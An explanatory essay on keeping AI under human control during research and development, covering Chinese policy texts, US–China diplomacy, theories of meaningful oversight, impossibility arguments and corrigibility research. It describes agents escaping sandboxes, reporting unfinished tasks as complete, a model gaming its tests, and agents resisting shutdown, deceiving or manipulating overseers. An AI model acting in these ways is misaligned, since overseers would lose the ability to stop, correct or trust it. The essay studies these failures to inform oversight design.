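# Keeping AI under human control during research and development: what the requirement demands in practice

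## Where the requirement comes from and what it says

Human control of an AI system is the continuing ability of identified people to direct, correct and stop it, and to have their decisions take effect. Governments and companies both promise to preserve it. The requirement that AI stay "always under human control" comes from Chinese policy. A state committee included it in a set of ethical norms in September 2021, and President Xi Jinping repeated it to President Donald Trump in September and again in November 2026. The norms also apply to research and development, although most people who hear the phrase probably think of finished products such as chatbots or self-driving cars. During research and development, a company, university or institute (the "developer") is still building the system, and hardly anyone outside can examine it.

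### How a model comes into being

Development starts with design, when a developer decides what the system is for, picks its structure, gathers data and sets aside computing power. For the largest models, the computing power alone costs so much that few managers would want to cancel halfway, so the decision to start is itself a point of control.

The next step is training. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer, rather than a person, adjusts them little by little so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In further rounds, the developer rewards answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. The model's abilities and habits come out of this process, and the engineers learn about many of them only afterwards. Much of the difficulty of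 controlling AI arises because nobody can look up the instruction behind a behavior, as they could in ordinary software, where somebody wrote each instruction.

So developers have staff, and sometimes outsiders, test what the model can do and look for dangerous behaviour, often on unfinished versions while training continues. Internal deployment follows testing or overlaps with it. The developer's own employees use the model, for instance to write code or run experiments, often before the public has it and sometimes without any public release. At this stage the model may already work as an agent, meaning that it carries out long tasks with tools and computer access instead of answering one question at a time. Release comes last. A developer can offer the model as a service on its own machines, which lets it switch the model off later. Or it can publish the weights (the trained parameters),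 after which anyone can run a copy and the developer cannot withdraw the model.

In practice, the stages don't always happen in order. Developers send a model back to training when it tests badly, and a model in internal use may help build its successor.

### Control, oversight and the distance between them

Human oversight is the watching, reviewing and intervening through which people exercise control. People can perform oversight without having control, as when an employee must sign off a log she has no time to read. Controllability is a property of the system and the arrangements around it. It depends on whether the model accepts a stop command, whether anyone on duty has the access to give one, and whether the command reaches every running copy.

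Loss of control is a state in which an AI system acts against the will of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it in time. The term is narrower than "escape". The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, mentions two incidents from the summer of 2026. In July, escaped agents of the US developer OpenAI intruded on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. Both systems got past their barriers, but whether anybody lost control in the sense defined above depends on how soon the responsible people noticed and whether they could then stop the system.

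People can also control an AI more or less closely. Suppose an agent spends a night repairing a company's software. An engineer can approve each action before the agent takes it, which is called having a human "in the loop". This gives the closest control when there are few actions, but nobody reads thousands of commands a night, so the engineer ends up approving many of them unread. Alternatively, the engineer can let the agent run, watch a log or wait for an alarm, and step in when something looks wrong (a human "on the loop"). Control then depends on the alarm coming early enough and the stop mechanism working. Managers exercise the least direct control. They decide whether the company uses the agent at all, which jobs it may do and what it can access, but they never see most of what it does. Developers normally combine these arrangements. A rule that requires "human control" without saying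 how close it must be leaves that choice to the developer, and the official texts differ on this point.

### The 2021 Ethical Norms

The same state committee issued a forerunner, a list of eight governance principles, in June 2019. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published an English version, *Translation* (2019). In it, AI is to be "secure/safe and controllable", and developers and users should have a strong sense of "self-discipline". The principles do not mention human control or include a right to stop a system.

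Both come from the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which the committee published on 25 September 2021. The Chinese text appears in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The norms set six basic requirements for everybody and 18 specific ones, which the committee divided among four kinds of activity: management (planning, rule-making and supervision), research and development, supply (production, operation and sales), and use.

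Article 3(4) lists four rights. Humans have full power to decide for themselves, and they may choose whether to accept a service that AI provides, withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and stop an AI system at any time. The provision ends with the aim of ensuring that AI is always under human control (始终处于人类控制之下).

Two of these rights, refusing a service and withdrawing from an interaction, are customers' rights, and a laboratory usually has no customers yet. The rights to decide and to stop still apply there, but the article identifies their holders only as "humans". A junior researcher who sees a training run going wrong and a chief executive who wants it to continue are both humans, and the article doesn't specify whose decision prevails. A right to stop a system also doesn't ensure that there is a working way to stop it.

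This article has two English translations, which differ in its two most important terms. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, refers to a right to "terminate" operations and to AI "under human control". AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a third party's translation in an online collection of AI laws and policies, uses "suspend" and "meaningful human control" instead.

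The Chinese verb is 中止, which means to break off something in progress and leaves open whether it resumes. Chinese legal writing uses a different word, 终止, which sounds the same, for ending something for good. "Suspend" is therefore closer. The difference matters in practice because a developer that can pause a model but can't shut it down for good would satisfy a duty to allow suspension but not a duty to allow termination. CSET translates the second phrase correctly, since the Chinese contains no word for "meaningful". The translator may have taken that adjective from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners use it to rule out control by a soldier who merely presses a button when a machine prompts him. Anyone who reads only the AGORA version will wrongly believe that China demanded control of a certain quality.

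The chapter on research and development runs from Article 10 to Article 13. Article 10 concerns self-discipline (自律), a developer's review and restraint of its own research without outside compulsion. Developers are to strengthen self-restraint, build ethics into every step of their work, carry out self-review of their own accord, strengthen self-management, and not engage in AI research that violates ethics. (The AGORA translation renders 自我审查 as "self-censorship", which is a possible meaning, but "self-review" makes more sense in a list of duties about one's own research.) The last duty is a prohibition, but the article leaves every task to the developer, so the developer who wants to run a project also judges whether it violates ethics.

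Article 11 covers data quality and compliance with data law. Article 12 comes closest to addressing control. It says developers should make their algorithms more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, make systems more resistant to interference, and "gradually" arrive at AI that people can verify, audit, supervise, trace and predict. "Gradually" was realistic, since nobody in 2021 could do all of this for a large model, but the committee set no date. Article 13 calls for stronger ethics review in data collection and algorithm development, but its purpose is to prevent bias and discrimination.

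Article 17 contains the duties that look most like practical control: preparing an emergency mechanism, monitoring the system in good time, and standing ready to help the relevant parties intervene. The committee placed that article in the chapter on supply, so it applies to those who produce, operate or sell AI products. The research chapter has no equivalent. Article 3 covers research, so the right to stop a system applies in laboratories too, but they get no procedure for exercising it.

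CSET points out in an introductory note that no article contains a penalty and that the document specifies no means of enforcement. Article 23 leaves interpretation and guidance to the committee, and Article 24 allows ministries, companies and universities to write more detailed rules of their own. Although the AGORA entry labels the norms "not yet enacted", they are guidance in force, not a draft, because under Article 25 they took effect on the day of publication. Chinese ministries have since moved part of the subject into regulation through ethics review measures. The draft, which CSET titles *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required developers to set up or outsource review committees, and the final trial version followed in April 2026.

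### From a principle to a scenario

The first AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024, describes what losing control would look like, which the norms do not. Chinese standards and security bodies drew it up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. According to The Straits Times, the framework does not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The second version, released in September 2025, starts the scenario earlier, with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in the system's intelligence.

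That addition matters more to developers than the talk of self-awareness. Testers have a chance to notice abilities that grow gradually from one version to the next, but a leap can happen between two tests. The 2025 drafters also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website connected with threats to human survival.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reports that an appendix to the second version puts loss of control at the top of its list. The appendix calls for "a human control system" at "critical stages" so that humans keep the final decision-making authority. For "extreme situations", the drafters suggested circuit breakers and one-click control. A circuit breaker usually cuts a system off automatically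 when it crosses a set limit, while one-click control lets a person cut it off immediately.

This is much more definite than Article 3(4). It combines approval at selected points with supervision and an emergency stop in between, though a developer would still have to decide which stages are critical and what triggers the stop. The switch also stops only the copies it is connected to. If a system has already replicated itself on machines outside the developer's reach, as the drafters feared it might, the switch does very little, so it works only if someone uses it early.

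The framework is not binding. Its acknowledgments include companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, so firms that would have to follow any later rules helped to shape it. Sheehan and Singer still expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, and some evidence supports them. Four months after the first version, the standards committee behind the framework had a draft map of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, it was inviting organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Joint guidelines on AI agents followed in May 2026. They are more specific and require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

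The same two analysts give reasons for caution. Loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in the framework, China's binding rules on AI so far have come mainly from the wish to control politically sensitive content, and Beijing, in their view, still gives development more weight than risk. They also observe that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Communist Party's control. In China, then, the "identified people" who can stop a system may well include officials as well as the developer's own staff, and the phrase could refer to either.

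### The phrase in diplomacy

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Full text*, the official English version of the address, Xi (2026) called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, and early warning and emergency response systems to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". The list begins with law, whereas the research chapter of 2021 began with self-discipline. He was speaking to governments, though, and in the next sentence he objected to countries that overstretch the concept of national security in AI, probably referring to US limits on chip exports.

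Two months later, at the White House on 24 September, Xi used the phrase again, speaking of a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control" (*'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*, The Business Times, 2026). Taken literally, the sentence covers development as well as the finished product, but the English rendering of a ceremonial remark is weak evidence of what he meant. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper read as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. His officials were less dismissive. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on the same day that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue.

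The governments then issued modest written statements. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) appeared at the end of the visit, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI, which describes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The passage refers to "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers usually reserve that term for systems far beyond human ability, but Trump prefers it as a name for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, reports the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology AI.

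Neither the quoted passage nor the Chinese bulletin mentions human control. The channel is also hard to assess. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would owe the other. It seems to be separate from the military hotlines, because ABC News listed faster work on military crisis communications as another item in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

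The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting, report Xi's view that the two countries should strengthen coordination, guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The last phrase matches Article 3(4) of the 2021 norms character for character, but the account presents it as Xi's view of what the two countries should do, not as something they agreed. Both this account and Xinhua's English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describe an agreed action plan for the general relationship. The Chinese account also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

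Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules at Shenzhen, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for the technology to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the same day, reports that the leaders agreed to set up such guardrails but doesn't say what they are, so developers have nothing specific to comply with. BigGo is a news aggregator, and its claim deserves little weight by itself. Both reports could be right, since a president can accept minimum rules between two countries and refuse a worldwide regime.

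The most concrete statement came a day later and concerned only the military. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). The two remarks are not quite consistent. "Any military decisions" would include decisions by an AI that sorts drone footage or schedules supply convoys. Later in the interview, Bessent spoke only of launching a "major military operation", which covers far fewer decisions.

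Yang and Wang's account does not mention such an agreement. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. The wording is also loose, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without being able to change it. Even on the most generous reading, the agreement covers only human approval of orders to launch an operation. A developer could train a model, test it and use it in-house with no working way to stop it, and still not breach anything Bessent described.

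## The conditions a system must meet to count as under human control

None of these official statements includes a test for whether a system is under human control. An inspector applying Article 3(4) of the Chinese norms could ask whether humans can stop the system, and the developer could point to a switch. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) describe the same gap from the engineer's side in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, writing that knowing human oversight matters doesn't settle what form it should take, who should do it, or at which stages.

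Researchers have proposed conditions that would fill the gap. Some apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines, and others to the person supervising it. A developer has to meet both kinds, because control fails if the arrangement is bad or the supervisor isn't paying attention.

### Tracking and tracing

The campaigners who demanded "meaningful human control" of weapons left open what makes control meaningful. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work that out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. According to that theory, a person controls an action if she would have acted differently given a strong enough reason, and if the way she reached her decision was her own (not the result of brainwashing, for example). They adapted these two requirements into conditions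 for machines, which they call tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons had been different, the system would have acted differently. One image classifier failed this condition even though it had told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to look for snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A record of correct answers therefore can't show that a system meets the condition. A tester has to change the instruction, or change the situation so that the same instruction calls for something else, and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

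The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs or operates the system understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although they all mean well, none of them satisfies the condition, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. The same thing can easily happen in a laboratory where one team studies a model's weaknesses and another approves its use.

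Appointing someone as responsible is not enough to achieve tracing. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. He argues that declaring the safety driver or a software engineer responsible would not have achieved tracing unless that person also had the training for the role and a technically feasible way to carry it out.

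The account has limits as a checklist. A system can be under meaningful control and still do something terrible, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, so meeting the conditions for control doesn't make a system safe. Kozlovski adds that reasons don't always favour one course of action. If a research agent can either finish on time or run one more check, and its team has good reasons for both, an observer can't tell which choice would count as tracking those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow people to exercise control from far away and long beforehand, through planning and design. That may be enough for a system whose planners foresaw everything, but developers notice mistakes after a run has begun, and somebody has to be able to intervene at that point.

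### The person on watch

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) asked what a human overseer needs to be effective. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and reason that a person can reliably avert a danger only if an action that averts it is open to her (causal power), she knows about the danger and the action (epistemic access), she can decide on the action and carry it through (self-control), and she wants to do so (fitting intentions). They define an overseer as effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. They also list circumstances that help or hinder each one, such as training, exhaustion and time pressure. Applied to a laboratory, their list suggests the following kinds of evidence.

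| Condition | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | In an unannounced drill, the person on duty halts every running copy within a set time | Nobody has tried the switch, it reaches only some machines, or it needs the approval of a manager who is asleep |
| Epistemic access | She finds faults that colleagues have planted, and can explain what each possible intervention would do | She sees only summary scores, or only the model's own account of its work |
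| Self-control | She finds planted faults as reliably at the end of a shift as at the start | Long, dull or exhausting shifts; approvals that take a second each |
| Fitting intentions | Colleagues who stopped a run without good cause kept their standing | She also answers for the project's deadline; the logs show good reasons to stop, and nobody ever did |

Causal power is the condition a developer can most easily fake, perhaps without meaning to. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to give a person influence. Examples include a broken stop button and a working procedure for raising an alarm in an organisation that ignores alarms by default.

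Epistemic access is difficult because much of what an overseer knows about an agent comes from the agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites a live trial in which agents reported tasks as complete although the state of the underlying system showed that they weren't. An overseer who reads only such reports has a full log but knows little about what the agent has done. Reliability can also weaken oversight. When a system has worked well for months, it is rational for a busy person to pay it less attention, and Sterz and colleagues warn that this can develop into what psychologists call learned carelessness. A developer's oversight may therefore be at its best in the first week.

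The overseer's intentions are the hardest condition to inspect, but an inspector can look at her incentives. A rule that requires her to file a report whenever she overrides the system is meant to make her accountable, but it can also discourage her from overriding it. Designers can't rule out bad intentions, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes, though satisfying work may make good ones more likely.

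The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that ended in a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. The finding doesn't show that such people perform worse, but it suggests that a developer who gives an overseer a title and no options shouldn't expect her to feel responsible. Because what people report can differ from what they do, researchers on partly automated driving now measure both, as in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). An inspector should likewise interview overseers and test them in a drill.

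Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough, even when they apply their conditions to the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act. That is reasonable for a general definition, but readers learn little from a developer's claim of "effective oversight" unless the developer also says how fast the oversight works, which copies of the system it covers and which dangers it guards against.

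### Whose control

So far "human" has meant whoever is on duty. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control always belongs to a particular person or group, and always at some level. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their view, this requires people to be able to set and change goals, and to have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. People also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the main one. This definition is broader than the ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. For example, a ministry whose software obeys every command could still lose control in their sense if its staff became unable to work without the software. But whose control it is also matters under the narrower definition, because one group can be in control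 of a situation when another has lost control of it.

At least three parties have a claim to control an AI system. A user wants an agent to do as she asks. The developer wants to be able to refuse some of her requests, change the model or withdraw it. The state may want to order or forbid any of these things. If a developer changes a model overnight and a hospital's scheduling agent behaves differently in the morning, the developer has used its control in a way that reduces the hospital's. If a government then orders the developer to restore the old version, control shifts again, though the system has been under human control throughout.

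Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track, because they regard that as a moral and political choice that depends on the setting. In easy cases, society has already made the choice. In Kozlovski's example, a passenger may want to get home for the football, but the self-driving car should still obey the traffic laws. Society has made no comparable choice for a model in training. Such a model usually has no outside users, so the conflict is among the people who want the run to continue, the people who are worried about it, and a state that may not know the run is happening.

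Even a single person's control can take several forms. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates four of them with a self-driving car. Under explicit control, a passenger tells the car to stop and it stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being told, because the passenger could do with the exercise. Systems further along this range may be more helpful, but a person's orders have less influence on what they do. For a stop command in a laboratory, a developer should want something close to explicit control, with a safe way of halting agreed beforehand, because a model that interprets the command could conclude that it doesn't have to stop.

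Developers can reduce some of the conflict by letting many people stop a run but only a few named people restart it. A worried junior researcher can then stop a run without first having to persuade the chief executive. This arrangement doesn't determine who sets the direction. A claim that a system is under human control is incomplete unless it specifies which people have control and what each of them can do.

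### What "always" covers

"Always" can't mean that a person approves every action, since agents take too many of them. Reviewing the overall pattern from time to time may reveal harm only after it is done. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that handles a university research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. The agent declines meetings for good reasons, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would be appalled by this pattern, yet she could have read any one of the refusals and approved it.

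This is a problem for the view that humans need to control only the decisions that matter. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes something similar, with a human in the loop where the risk is high or medium and on the loop where it is low. That makes sense when people can identify the risky decisions in advance, as they often can with a medical diagnosis, but in the students' case no single decision was risky.

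Baum and colleagues propose that people exercise more of their control before the agent starts. The person responsible writes down the agent's purposes, the actions and data that are off limits, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand back to a human. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the document. They admit that the document is only a statement of intent unless some mechanism makes the agent follow it, and they conclude that deployment should wait if no mechanism is good enough. Their proposal is about systems in use, so it fits a developer's internal agents better than a training run.

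The most workable reading of "always" is that people must be able to intervene at every moment, even if they rarely do. This is still demanding because it applies to every copy of the system and every stage, though the means change from one stage to the next. Managers can cancel a design, engineers can halt training or go back to an earlier version, and during internal use control depends largely on limits to the agent's access. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer meet this standard, since nobody can switch off all the copies.

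### A project with a working stop button

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model to repair faulty software. The run takes six weeks, and an automatic checker rewards the model whenever the repaired program passes a set of tests. Mara, an engineer, watches the run at night. She has a stop button, which the company tries out every month, and it has always halted training within a minute.

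By the third week, some of the model's "repairs" merely recognise the tests and return the expected answers. That week the company saves a copy of the half-trained model and lends it to another team, which uses it as an agent to write more tests for the checker. The copy writes tests that are easy to fool in the same way, and the scores rise.

Tracking has failed because the company wants working software and the model responds to whether the tests pass, much as the classifier responded to snow. Tracing has also failed. A researcher on the day shift has noticed the trick but assumes Mara would stop the run if it were serious. Mara knows the run is her responsibility but believes the tests are sound.

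Mara has adequate self-control because she is rested and attentive. Her epistemic access is poor because her screen shows the scores but none of the repaired code. Her intentions are under pressure because stopping the run wastes a day of expensive computing, requires a written justification and counts against her at the end of the year. She has complete causal power over the training run but none over the copy, which runs on the other team's machines under an account she has never heard of.

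In the fifth week she hears about the trick over lunch and presses the button that night. Training halts within a minute, but the copy goes on writing bad tests until morning, and those tests remain in the checker for the next run. The button worked as its makers promised, but for two weeks the one person who could press it had no reason to, and when she did, it stopped only one of the two systems that mattered.

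An inspector who checked only for a stop button would have missed these problems, but the company could fix them with routine measures. It could withhold some tests from the model and have people review a sample of its repairs. It could keep a register of the model's copies and connect them all to the same stop button. It could also send the researcher's findings to the person with authority over the run and make someone else responsible for the deadline.

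### Is permanent control impossible?

Some researchers think that no arrangement of this kind can work for ever. One of their arguments builds on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever (the halting problem). Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this result to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021).

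Suppose somebody has a perfect harm checker, which can correctly determine whether running any program on any input will harm people. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes, so running the checker on it would show whether T finishes. Turing proved that it's impossible to determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

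Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They define containment as blocking the system when there is reason to predict that it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. No program can do this, because it would have to decide whether any given program would do harm, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a controller that never allows a harmful action and never blocks a harmless one. A cautious controller that blocks every action it cannot show to be harmless is still possible, though it would also stop a good deal of harmless work. The proof also doesn't apply to a person who halts the system at the first sign of trouble without predicting anything, though she needs the trouble to develop slowly enough. Alfonseca and colleagues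 observe that people run billions of programs every day without any proof of safety and come to no harm. They doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Their doubt seems fair, but it is a judgement and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Yampolskiy makes a wider case. He points out that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, and he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that humans who stay in charge may give contradictory or malicious orders, while putting the machine in charge leaves humans without control, so neither option provides both control and safety. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks a later interview with him down into premises. According to these premises, keeping such a system safe permanently would be like building a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software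 ever written would have to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, and a risk to human existence allows no second attempt. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code outside, where no check could reach them.

The weak point in Yampolskiy's argument is the demand for zero bugs. Physics forbids perpetual motion, whereas the claim about software is a generalisation from experience, though a very well supported one. More importantly, control as the ability to correct and stop a system requires people to notice errors in time, not to prevent them all. Yampolskiy would answer that a superintelligence's first serious error might leave no chance to correct it. The disagreement is therefore about whether errors will remain recoverable, and his argument assumes that they won't without proving it. He accepts that people can fully verify a simple, fixed program such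 as one that plays noughts and crosses. Everything that laboratories now build lies between that program and his worst case.

The best-known reply to the mathematical argument is that engineers don't have to build an arbitrary AI. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can verify an arbitrary AI, but argue that engineers can start from parts with proven properties, combine them in ways that preserve those properties, and make sure that the system always halts. Similarly, engineers can vouch for a bridge they designed so that they could calculate its loads, even though nobody can assess every conceivable pile of steel.

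The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) acknowledges the difficulty of exhaustive testing. A simple neural network with fixed-length inputs always finishes its calculation, so in principle a tester could try every input. But an input of L bits requires 2 to the power L trials, and 300 bits, or about 37 characters of plain text, already give more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The preprint therefore suggests a filter, in which a second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system can then never produce an output that the judge would reject.

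That guarantee depends on the judge, and nobody knows how to write a program that recognises every unacceptable output. It also fails when a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent, because the agent may never halt and a series of steps can be unacceptable even if the judge approved each one. Melo and colleagues would impose a hard limit on the number of steps, which restores the guarantee of halting but still leaves the sequence as a whole unjudged. They acknowledge that a decidable question can still have an unfavourable answer. Nobody has shown that a system as capable as today's language models could be built from proven parts.

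Gumbau Mezquita (2026) takes this criticism further in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He grants that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but shows that in the worst case the check takes an unmanageable amount of computation. His more important result is that even if a system is safe now, no general algorithm can determine whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself, if the kind of modification it makes can turn a safe system into an unsafe one. He argues that asking a second AI to supervise doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. He adds that none of this shows such systems to be unsafe.

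Like the earlier theorem, this one rules out a method that works for every system and every change, but developers could still examine each new version afresh. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the new version would already be acting during the examination. In a laboratory, the developer can avoid this by keeping the new version switched off until the examination is over. That isn't possible for a model that alters itself while it works, so a developer who takes "always" seriously has a strong reason not to let a model do so. Even when a new version can be kept switched off, the theorems only leave open the possibility of an adequate check. Developers currently have tests on samples of a model's behaviour, which prove nothing about untested inputs.

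## Designing systems that accept correction and shutdown

Mara's stop button always halted training because the model had no way to interfere with it. An agent with access to the company's computers might be able to interfere by editing the script that shuts it down, starting a copy of itself on another machine, or writing a report so reassuring that nobody thinks of stopping it. The value of the right to stop in the 2021 norms therefore depends partly on how the system responds when someone tries to stop it. Researchers use "corrigibility" to mean a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown without resisting or manipulating people.

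### Why a goal can work against the off switch

Suppose an agent's only goal is to repair as many faulty programs as it can, and an engineer decides to shut it down after it has repaired 50 out of 100. Blocking her is better by the agent's own measure because it may then repair all 100, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because an agent can rarely do much for its goal once it is off.

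*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies this argument to correction as well as shutdown. If programmers give an agent the wrong goal and later try to replace that goal, the agent will achieve less of the original goal after the change. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change or hide the mistake, even if it understands which goal they intended.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and that some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, may weigh against resisting shutdown. He also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes might still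 be as likely as not to steal an albino one. Present models generalise much better than that. Another well-known proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, rearranges an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes and shows that most of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), this reveals little about how any actual agent will behave, since training doesn't pick rewards by shuffling them.

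These objections are convincing against the idea that resistance is close to inevitable. But Thorstad is arguing against the claim that people would struggle to shut down an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe, and he doesn't expect critics to deny that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. A developer also needs to be able to stop an agent that is merely deleting the wrong files. Respect for human life wouldn't make that agent accept shutdown if it believed the files were the right ones.

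### What correctable systems do, and why simple fixes fail

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a broken stop button, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates other systems.

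An agent that halts on command could still fail most of this list. If it has started helper agents that ignore the command, halting it achieves little.

Soares and colleagues want a design in which the agent has nothing to gain from resisting correction or shutdown. They reject the obvious remedy of deducting points whenever the agent lies or blocks the shutdown button, because the agent would still gain from resisting and so would have a reason to look for forms of resistance that the programmers' definition didn't cover.

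Rewarding the agent for shutting down is no better unless the amount is exactly right. If the agent expects to earn 10 points from its ordinary work, a reward of 4 for shutting down on command gives it a reason to keep people away from the button, while a reward of 15 gives it a reason to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends setting the reward high on purpose by making shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent that escaped control would switch itself off instead of harming people. The paper treats manipulation as a manageable problem, but the agent would still have a reason to cause alarm.

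In *Utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI then has a reason to seize the detonator or the guard. Armstrong's solution was to remove that reason by setting the AI's reward, at every moment, to exactly the level that makes it indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues worked out a version of this idea. Let N be the agent's score for ordinary work and S its score for shutting down properly. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives S plus a compensation, which for each action equals

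E[N, given that nobody presses] − E[S, given that somebody presses],

where E stands for the expected (average) value. The S terms cancel on average, so the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses. It does shut down on command, and it won't give up even a fraction of a point to make pressing more or less likely. Two problems remain, however.

One problem concerns the systems the agent creates. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the stop button would take an extra minute. If the agent skips this step, it will do badly on S when somebody presses the button, but the compensation will rise to offset the loss. The agent therefore skips the step, however little time it would take and however dangerous the machines are.

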